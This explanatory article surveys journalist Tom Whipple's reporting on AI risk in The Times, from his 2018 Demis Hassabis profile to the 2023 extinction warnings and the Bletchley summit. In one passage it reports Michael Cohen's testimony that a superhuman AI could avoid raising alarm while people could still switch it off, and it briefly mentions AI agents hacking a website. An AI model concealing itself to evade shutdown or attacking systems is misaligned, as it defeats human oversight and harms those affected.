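# Tom Whipple's reporting in The Times on AI risk and AI safety researchers

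## Who is Tom Whipple, and what is their role at The Times?

Tom Whipple is a British journalist who has worked for The Times, the London daily newspaper, since 2006. He was its science editor from 2012 to 2024 and is now a science correspondent and columnist there. His beat is all of science and now includes artificial intelligence (AI). He covers what AI systems can do, whether they might one day cause a catastrophe, and the researchers who think they might.

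A few terms recur in that coverage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment, a large part of that work, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A superintelligence would be an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

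### From mathematics to the science desk

Whipple studied mathematics and then computing at Churchill College, Cambridge, until 2004. That is useful preparation for reading technical papers on AI, although he finished more than a decade before researchers invented the design behind today's large language models. He also wrote features for the student newspaper, none of them science journalism, and The Guardian twice named him student feature writer of the year. The science writer Cecilia Grimaldi writes in *A Day in the Life of Tom Whipple*, a 2024 profile for the Association of British Science Writers, that his student articles ranged from British politics to an interview with the Naked Rambler, a man who crossed Britain without clothes to protest against the country's attitude to nudity.

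Whipple freelanced for a year, with some articles in The Guardian, but did not earn enough to live on. He then went to Sri Lanka on a gap-year scheme and worked for an English-language newspaper, covering the aftermath of a tsunami and the last stages of the civil war. That did not pay enough either. Back in Britain, he did work placements and then spent two years earning very little at The Times before asking the deputy editor for advice. He went on to a junior position on the foreign desk, then worked as a features writer and as a science correspondent. He took over as science editor in 2012 when the previous editor left, and told Grimaldi with a straight face that he got the job thanks to his "amazing mathematical prowess".

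Biographies differ by a year on when Whipple began reporting on science. *Communicating maths* (2022), a podcast interview from the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics research centre in Cambridge, gives 2011, while publicity for Whipple's own podcast gives 2012. These dates could both be right, since Whipple was science correspondent before becoming science editor.

The end of Whipple's time as science editor is harder to date. Many biographies, including LoveReading's *Books By Tom Whipple*, still give him that title. On 3 June 2025, The Times itself called him science editor of The Times and The Sunday Times in publicity for *Making Science with Tom Whipple*, its podcast about the human stories behind discoveries. Either the change came after 2024 or the paper's publicity was out of date.

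The answer makes little difference to anyone reading the articles. At a British newspaper, a specialist "editor" is often the senior reporter on a subject and does not necessarily run a section. Grimaldi's profile, written while Whipple was editor, describes someone who spends the day finding and writing stories. The column is the more important part of Whipple's present job, because a columnist is free to argue for a position.

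Whipple also appears regularly on Times Radio, and he presented eight of the eleven editions of the BBC radio programme *Inside Science* between 2 July and 10 September 2026. The last of these was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. The guests were Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had investigated a website hack by OpenAI's agents, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who spoke about how to align AI with humanity's hopes. In its notes to the edition, *What AI agents talk about behind your back* (2026), the BBC asks whether this is the most important story the programme will ever cover or "all just credulous sci fi hype".

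That question is not good evidence of the presenter's own state of mind, because programme notes are meant to draw listeners, and several producers and an editor share the credit for the edition. The same goes for the notes to the 23 July edition, in which the BBC promises that the mathematician Kit Yates will reassure "Tom" that AI, even if it might one day kill everybody, can at least disprove an 87-year-old conjecture. That line is a joke written by somebody on the programme, and it may or may not reflect a worry that Whipple has.

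Whipple was named science journalist of the year at the Press Awards for 2020 for reporting on the pandemic. The nominated articles listed in the Society of Editors' *Science Journalist of the Year* include one on what science could and could not tell parents about sending children back to school. Whipple's March 2025 column on the dispute over the origins of Covid won the 2026 Harding Prize, which rewards work that helps people make up their own minds on the best evidence, according to the University of Cambridge Statistical Laboratory's *The Harding Prize for Trustworthy Communication*. Whipple also sits on the advisory group of the Science Media Centre, a London organisation that puts journalists in touch with scientists. The group meets three times a year to advise the staff, according to the Centre's *Governance* page. Neither the awards nor the advisory role is evidence of an opinion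 about AI.

### How Whipple works

"There isn't a normal day," Whipple told Grimaldi, but his mornings usually centre on embargoed papers. These are studies that scientific journals send to reporters before publication, on condition that nobody prints anything until a set hour. The embargo gives reporters time to read the study and phone the scientists, and their stories all appear at once. Whipple handles three or more pieces on a hectic day and perhaps one on a calm day. He fits slower work, such as a book review or a long feature, around them.

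Whipple spends only about half of the job in the office. The rest might involve researching the space economy or tasting laboratory-made sausages in the Netherlands. AI appears once in the profile, in a mention of a trip to Venice to look at the intersection of AI and modern art.

Whipple gave his most detailed account of journalism's rules in written answers to the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body that had asked how journalists handle evidence about medicines. His firmest rule was about press releases from universities and journals. He wrote that journalists should take all the responsibility for accuracy and that "an article should not be based on a press release". He did not blame press officers for having their own goals, such as getting coverage. He thought it was the reporter's job to work out what kind of study lay behind the release and whether it had found a cause or only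 an association.

Whipple complained most sharply about statistics, finding it extraordinary how many scientists treat odds ratios as if they were risks. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 people who take a drug get headaches, compared with 20 of every 100 who do not. The risk is twice as high for those who take the drug, but the odds ratio is about 2.7 (40/60 divided by 20/80). A press release that reports this as "2.7 times as likely" exaggerates the effect, and a reporter who has already pitched the story on that figure must tell the news editor that it is weaker than promised. Whipple also thought that newspapers should ideally report absolute risk (here, 20 extra people in every 100), because a risk can double and still be tiny.

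The Academy asked Whipple how a reporter divides space between experts with opposing views. Whipple replied that the question hardly applied to this kind of reporting. If somebody thinks a new paper is rubbish, Whipple puts the criticism at the bottom of the article, perhaps with a flag near the top. If the critic makes a compelling case, Whipple drops the story. A published story has therefore passed a fairly modest test, which is that no critic Whipple heard from gave a good enough reason to drop it. Findings that are controversial, or that bear directly on major decisions by patients, call for outside comment in any case.

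Whipple's answer on who counts as an expert was "Decent university, PhD in relevant discipline !" He judged campaign groups case by case: he trusted Cancer Research UK, a charity with no obvious conflict of interest, and trusted Greenpeace less. He would not normally write up preliminary work, such as experiments on cells.

All of this concerns medical papers and applies only partly to warnings about AI. A reporter can read a drug trial the evening before it comes out and check the numbers. A warning that AI may escape human control in ten years often comes as an open letter or a remark in an interview, with no results section to check. The test of expertise is also harder to apply, because it is not obvious which discipline is relevant. A doctorate in computer science qualifies someone to explain how a large language model works, but perhaps less clearly to forecast how the widespread use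 of such models will change society.

### On being a science journalist

Whipple does not think a science journalist needs a scientific background. Being able to decipher a paper helps, but Grimaldi puts his own success down to curiosity, intellectual humility and a way with words. The advice to newcomers is to stay flexible and write about many things, partly because there are few jobs in science writing and specialising at once, Whipple said, "requires someone like me to die".

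Whipple said more about his methods in a talk to students at Imperial College London in November 2020. In *A conversation with Tom Whipple, Science editor of the Times*, the student reporter Allana Cullen passes on three tips from the talk. The first is to interview the scientists and ask why the finding interests them and how they got it, because a human voice is better than the ready-made quotations in a press release. The second is to read the paper itself. The third is to prefer features to hard news, because science comes across better in a longer piece with people in it than in the usual format of a headline, the breakthrough, and then details in descending order of importance.

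According to the talk, a reporter who is worried about accuracy can send a scientist a paragraph before publication to check the technical content, but does not need to let the scientist approve the whole article. A writer who cannot explain something without jargon has probably not understood it yet and should do more research. That seems a good test for AI coverage, where articles can use a word like "alignment" throughout without explaining what it means.

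Whipple's other remarks show the same liking for people and process. Whipple, who has interviewed Stephen Hawking, told Grimaldi that the big names and obvious breakthroughs are rarely the interesting part. A favourite subject was the kilogram, which for more than a century was defined by a single guarded cylinder of platinum and iridium. The cylinder turned out to be losing micrograms, and in 2018 scientists from many countries voted to define the unit by a constant of quantum physics instead. The story involved history, culture and hardware as well as physics. In a statement published in Podcasting Today's *The Times launches new science podcast with Tom Whipple*, he called science a matter of "muddling through far more than certainty".

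In March 2022, Whipple also asked a group of mathematicians how to train their colleagues to communicate, and how they could work effectively with journalists and policymakers (Newton Gateway, 2022). In his answers to the Academy, he said he had no role in educating the public beyond explaining a story as accessibly as possible, which may involve saying how good the evidence is.

### News, features, reviews and columns

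Whipple writes in four forms, and a sentence about AI means something different in each.

A news story consists mostly of claims attributed to other people. Suppose a reporter opens a story by writing that AI could wipe out humanity within decades, according to leading computer scientists. The sentence is accurate if the scientists think so, even if the reporter privately considers them deluded or too calm. Some of the reporter's judgement shows in whom they quote and whether they put the critic at the top or the bottom, but it is mainly a judgement that the claim is worth a reader's time.

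Features are longer and leave more room for the writer, who may describe scenes and character and say what seemed persuasive or odd. Most of the argument still comes from the people in the piece. In a review, the writer gives their own verdict on the book, but the summary presents the book's argument. A reviewer can therefore spend several paragraphs setting out an author's case for disaster without endorsing it, and can find a book gripping but still think it is wrong.

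Journalists speak directly in their columns, so Whipple's columns are the best evidence of what Whipple thinks. They may still leave Whipple's position unclear, because a columnist can spend a whole piece laying out a dispute without settling it. One of Whipple's columns won the Harding Prize, which rewards writing that informs without trying to persuade.

Headlines in any form are weak evidence because editors usually write them. Whipple described to the Academy how much can happen outside the specialist's control. A news agency can write up a study and leave out that the subjects were mice. The news editors then demand a similar story or, worse, print the agency's version without asking the science writer. This is slightly at odds with the talk at Imperial, where, in Cullen's paraphrase, science stories were among the least subject to editorial pressure. Perhaps both are true, and the pressure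 on a science desk comes more from haste than from politics.

The distinction between articles and columns matters for everything Whipple has published on AI, including an article of 3 June 2023. The Times is behind a paywall, so the evidence for Whipple's views on AI comes from the bylined articles and columns that are open to read. Interviews, profiles and programme notes provide background.

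## How did Whipple report the AI warnings and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023?

Whipple's main known piece on AI risk in 2023 is *How does AI threaten us* (2023), which The Times published on 3 June, while he was science editor. It came out four days after the second of two public warnings about AI that spring.

The first warning was the pause letter, published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. According to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, they also wanted new AI regulators, strict certification, and rules on liability for harm caused by AI. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*,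 reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures by 29 March, including those of Musk and Wozniak. Stuart Russell also signed it. The second warning was the extinction statement, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group. In a single sentence, its signatories called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

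The statement was only 22 words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the group had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Keeping it short probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it left journalists to explain how AI might cause human extinction and what anyone could do about it.

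Those are more or less the two questions in the full headline of Whipple's article, "How does AI threaten us — and can we make it safe?" The article is behind the paywall. Its headline, byline and date are public, but readers cannot tell from them which threats Whipple described, how he thought each might come about, whom he quoted or which remedies he thought would work. The headline would suit an explanatory article by a sceptic about as well as one by a believer, so its first half does not show that Whipple thought AI does threaten us.

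The Center for AI Safety lists the article on its press page, so the group noticed it and perhaps welcomed the coverage. The listing does not show that Whipple agreed with the group.

### Other stories in The Times

No other report by Whipple on the two letters, Hinton's departure from Google or the hearings in Parliament has turned up outside the paywall, though he may have written some that are behind it. Hinton's resignation, shortly before the extinction statement, was itself a major story. He left to speak freely about the risks of AI, and said he had some regrets about his life's work.

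The Times covered the warnings, and other publications quoted three of its stories. None of those publications named the reporter, so the stories cannot be credited to Whipple.

The earliest report concerned a hearing on 25 January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there, as witnesses in the first session. Cohen told MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He argued that an AI smarter than people in every domain could presumably avoid raising any alarm while they could still switch it off. Osborne thought that the United States and China, and the technology firms, were in an arms race and seemed willing to abandon caution to get ahead. He also saw some grounds for hope, since countries had been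 fairly good at regulating nuclear weapons and might agree similar treaties on AI.

The Times added that many scientists who work with AI seemed to share these concerns, according to The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’*, a digest of the coverage. It cited a New York University survey in which more than a third of 327 such scientists agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Time magazine had taken some encouragement from the same survey, because the other 64% did not agree. The survey supports neither reading well, because a scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 50% could both call it plausible, and a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war need not mean extinction.

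The second story was on the front page of 31 May, the day after the extinction statement. According to Tomorrow's Papers, a website that reproduces front pages, the story quoted a critic, Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who said that AI "can create huge destruction short of existential risk". She thought talk of extinction distracts from more pressing problems that the heads of certain companies would prefer not to face, such as damage to democracy.

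Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a historical argument for a similar view that November in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin recalled that governments had once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. The comparison is good if an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as the cyber one turned out to be, which the signatories of the extinction statement dispute.

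Many people were still unfamiliar with the debate after three years of such coverage. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI company, and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that week, as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. The heads of some of the same labs had signed a warning about that risk in May 2023.

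### The "two years" story

The third story led the paper on Tuesday 6 June, three days after Whipple's article. It began with a warning from Matt Clifford, an AI adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, that AI systems would be powerful enough to "kill many humans" within two years.

Clifford was annoyed enough to post parts of the interview transcript on Twitter. Asked about the timing, he had replied that no one knows and that two years was "at the very most bullish end of the spectrum". He had added that credible people, such as Yann LeCun of Meta, thought it could be decades. The Church Times media column *Press* (2023) called this "almost the exact opposite" of the view The Times had attributed to him.

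That seems slightly unfair to The Times. Clifford did say that the models he expected in two years could pose threats that "could kill many humans, not all humans". His remark that LeCun thinks "we have no idea how to get there" sounds more like an answer about much more advanced AI. Still, readers couldn't have told from the story's opening how uncertain he was.

Clifford explained his position more fully on 8 November, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He told MPs that the risk from existing models was relatively low, and that it was an open question whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish. He was more concerned about the models due in 2024, on which he expected companies to have spent 10 to 100 times as much as on GPT-4. That expected spending also shows how little the labs had heeded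 the pause letter.

The two-year period in Clifford's warning ended in June 2025 without a catastrophe of that kind. This does not quite prove him wrong, because he was warning about what AI systems would be able to do, and a dangerous ability can exist for some time before anybody uses it.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Sunak held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023, with Clifford as one of his two representatives. The 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI and agreed to produce a scientific report and hold two more summits. A smaller group, without China, agreed with nine AI companies that governments would help test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release.

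No report on the summit under Whipple's byline is available outside the paywall.

More has come of the promise to test AI models than of the promise to pass laws. Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which still tests leading companies' models in late 2026. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that included binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the new government had not introduced them by July 2025, when Ritchie and colleagues published their history. The further summits did take place, in South Korea and then in Paris. But by the Paris meeting in 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025).

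## What has Whipple written about AI safety researchers, their arguments and what AI can do?

Whipple has probably written about AI many times since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but no interview, book review, column or report on the new models under his byline has turned up outside the paywall. The best evidence of how he handles the subject is an older profile of Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The Times Magazine published it on 15 December 2018 under the title *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*.

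Hassabis builds AI and is not a safety researcher, so the profile's readers get the case for worrying about AI second-hand, from someone with reasons to play it down. He is still relevant to the later argument because he signed the extinction statement in 2023.

### Demis Hassabis and DeepMind

Hassabis was 42 when Whipple met him. At 12 he was the world's second-best chess player of his age, behind Judit Polgar, who became the finest female player in history. He gave up top-flight chess soon afterwards because he thought he was better as a generalist. At 16 he worked on Theme Park, a computer game with a rudimentary AI that responded to how people played. It sold 15 million copies. He then took a computing degree at Cambridge, ran his own games company, and did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience to find ideas that computer scientists did not yet have. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with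 Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, and Google bought it four years later for £400 million.

Hassabis described all this as "a pretty coordinated plan". Whipple believed him, and thought this was perhaps the most astonishing thing about Hassabis's career. A more sceptical interviewer might have wondered whether Hassabis was seeing some of the plan only in hindsight, as successful people tend to.

The profile is friendly throughout. Whipple calls Hassabis "the computer scientist's computer scientist" and finds him depressingly normal for a former prodigy. He teases the staff for tucking in their T-shirts and seeming like people who spent their childhoods in Games Workshop, a chain of fantasy wargaming shops. But Whipple studied computing at Cambridge too, and seems to feel at home among them. The intellectual excitement of the place impressed him.

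### What AlphaZero could do

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess and the board game Go, prompted the interview. Whipple himself called it the culmination of "the most astonishing story so far in the history of artificial intelligence". He wrote that one could argue the program was intelligent, but that philosophers have plenty of disputes about that.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had needed programmers and grandmasters to teach it how to play well. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses those estimates to look ahead and choose each move until the game ends. It then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves that ranked highest in the search and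 to the actual result, and plays again. The early games are nearly random, but a better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from.

Whipple got the main point right, that a single method worked for very different games without any human examples, but he was looser on the details. He compared AlphaZero to a baby learning to walk over "tens of thousands of games". DeepMind's paper, published in Science a week before the profile, gives a figure of 44 million games for chess alone, played on thousands of specialised chips, and no baby gets nearly that much practice. Hassabis told Whipple that the program could play randomly in the morning and be superhuman by tea. That was accurate, since it overtook the leading chess program after about four hours.

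Whipple also wrote that AlphaZero could beat the best human at Go by the end of its training. It surely could have, but the programs that beat the champions in 2016 and 2017 were versions of the earlier AlphaGo, which had first learned from records of human games. His account simplifies the history, but this does little harm in a magazine profile.

Whipple wrote that winning a few board games does not solve intelligence, because life lacks the clear rules and outcomes of chess. He expected the approach that won those games to work on real problems that resemble chess, where the solution is a path through a huge number of combinations. His example was protein folding, how a protein takes its shape, which matters for designing new drugs. Two weeks earlier, DeepMind had won a competition to predict those shapes.

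Protein folding gets only a few sentences in the profile, but it turned out to matter more than the chess. Hassabis forecast that AI would before long be able to do a scientist's job, forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment, and that it might achieve something "at the Nobel prize level". Whipple teased him about his "dreams of Stockholm". Six years later Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program. The introduction to a dialogue between Manyika and Hassabis on AI and science credits AlphaFold with solving a fifty-year-old problem.

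The forecast was right about the prize but only partly right about the method, because AlphaFold predicts structures and does not come up with hypotheses or experiments. AI has since moved closer to doing that, at least in mathematics, as with the disproved conjecture mentioned on *Inside Science*.

The profile comes closest to AI safety research in a remark about how little people understand the programs they make. Whipple called this one of the weirdest things about AI, and wrote that a program's workings can become as opaque to outsiders as a human brain. Hassabis was using chess to study those workings. He plays well enough to recognise what AlphaZero is doing when it moves a knight six times to reach the right square, and he hoped this would give him some insight into how such programs handle problems he does not understand, such as proteins.

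Whipple treats this opacity as a curiosity, but many safety researchers consider it a central worry. If nobody can tell how a system chooses its actions, it is hard to check whether it is pursuing the goal its makers intended. AlphaZero's goal, winning, was easy to specify, and it found ways to win that nobody had taught it, such as sacrificing pieces to open up an attack. Such strategies are beautiful in chess because the rules already forbid everything the players want to forbid. Outside chess, people care about many things that they forget to write down, and a capable system might reach its goal in an unexpected way that damages some of those things. Whipple mentions most parts of this argument in the profile (the single goal, the surprising strategies, the opacity and the messiness of real life), but he does not connect them.

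### The "robot apocalypse problem"

Whipple discusses the dangers of AI near the end of the profile, beginning with medical records. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's data protection law, censured the Royal Free Hospital in London for not doing enough to inform patients before it gave their data to DeepMind. A month before the profile came out, DeepMind announced that its health business would move to Google, and people were calling for stronger guarantees about patient data. Whipple expected the company or society to deal with most problems of this kind.

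Whipple thought "the most fundamental" problem was whether anyone should develop true AI at all, and that this problem was unlikely ever to go away. The ranking was his own judgement, but he attributed the worry to "some", without saying who they were or how they thought a catastrophe would happen. He gave the possible end of humanity a jokey name, the "robot apocalypse problem", and less detail than the data dispute, for which he named a regulator and a hospital and gave a date.

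Two of the most famous people to have warned about AI by 2018 appear in the article, but Whipple doesn't mention their warnings. Stephen Hawking is next to Hassabis in one of the photographs, and Whipple compares DeepMind's ambition to Elon Musk's.

Whipple introduces Hassabis's reply as "a rehearsed answer", of the kind that everyone in the field has, and writes that Hassabis "positions himself" as cautiously concerned but not hyperbolic. Both phrases keep the answer at a slight distance. Put in order, the argument that Whipple reports is roughly this:

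1. Some of the world's most important problems, from Alzheimer's disease to climate change, are hugely complex, and people are making almost no progress on them.
2. Solving them will take an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology.
3. Human behaviour does not look like improving that much.
4. AI could transform technology on the necessary scale, and it is on its way.
5. AI brings ethical problems of its own, but people can deal with them.
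6. So the world has better prospects with AI than without it.

The conclusion depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Somebody who expects AI to escape human control could accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion. Premise 5 is also the only one that Whipple gives entirely in paraphrase, so readers do not learn how Hassabis would have defended it, or whether "ethical problems" was meant to include extinction.

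Premise 2 also seems too strong. Steady, unspectacular progress might be enough for some of these problems, and the benefits Hassabis had in mind may not all need the same kind of AI. Google bought DeepMind to work towards artificial general intelligence, which Whipple explains as programs that are good at many things instead of one. AlphaFold is good at one thing, and if narrow programs like it could do much of the research on disease, the case for building a general system would be weaker. Hassabis could reply that climate change and Alzheimer's are too complex for narrow programs.

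Hassabis also compares a world with AI to a world without it, whereas many people who worry about AI want to build it later, once they know better how to control it. That choice depends on very uncertain numbers. Suppose a ten-year delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average, even ignoring future generations. Dementia kills roughly two million people a year, so if a cure came ten years late, about 20 million more people would die. On those figures the delay is worth it. It might not be if AI would also have cured most other diseases, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes. It also would not be worth it if the ten years made AI no safer.

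None of this comes up in the profile. Whipple does not print a follow-up question or quote a critic. He writes that Hassabis "is not focusing on the apocalypse" for now, and returns to chess. That was a reasonable choice for a magazine portrait in 2018, when the most impressive AI in the article played board games, but it means that Hassabis faces only a general objection and his answer goes unchallenged.

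### What happened to Hassabis's reassurances

Hassabis sounded more worried a few years later. In January 2023, he gave what Time called a "stark warning" in *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, and advised against moving fast and breaking things. By the end of May he had signed the extinction statement.

This may have been a change of emphasis more than a change of mind, since a person can think both that AI is humanity's best hope and that it might kill everyone. DeepMind's competitive position had also changed, and its caution is less useful if its competitors are not cautious. In 2018 Whipple could describe DeepMind as the world's leading AI company, and Hassabis could expect to set the pace himself. By the time of the later interview, OpenAI's ChatGPT had gone viral, and Time observed that a field once confined to a few rich technology companies was opening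 up.

The profile's account of Google has aged worst. Whipple wrote that when Google bought DeepMind, the company "gained freedom" as well as cash. Hassabis admitted to trade-offs, and Whipple noted that he now had a boss, but both thought he had done well out of the deal. Hassabis had escaped the earnings calls and quarterly targets of running a listed company, and could get on with research that Google did not expect to turn a quick profit. Whipple called it "a Manhattan Project of computing". He presumably meant its scale and ambition, and he did not comment on the comparison with the atomic bomb.

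The profile leaves out that Hassabis also obtained a pledge from Google in 2014 that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes or weapons. The pledge was gone by April 2025, when Time published *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Time's explanation was that Google has more leverage over Hassabis "than he might like to admit", because his life's goal, artificial general intelligence, takes huge amounts of computing power, which only a few companies have. By then, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.
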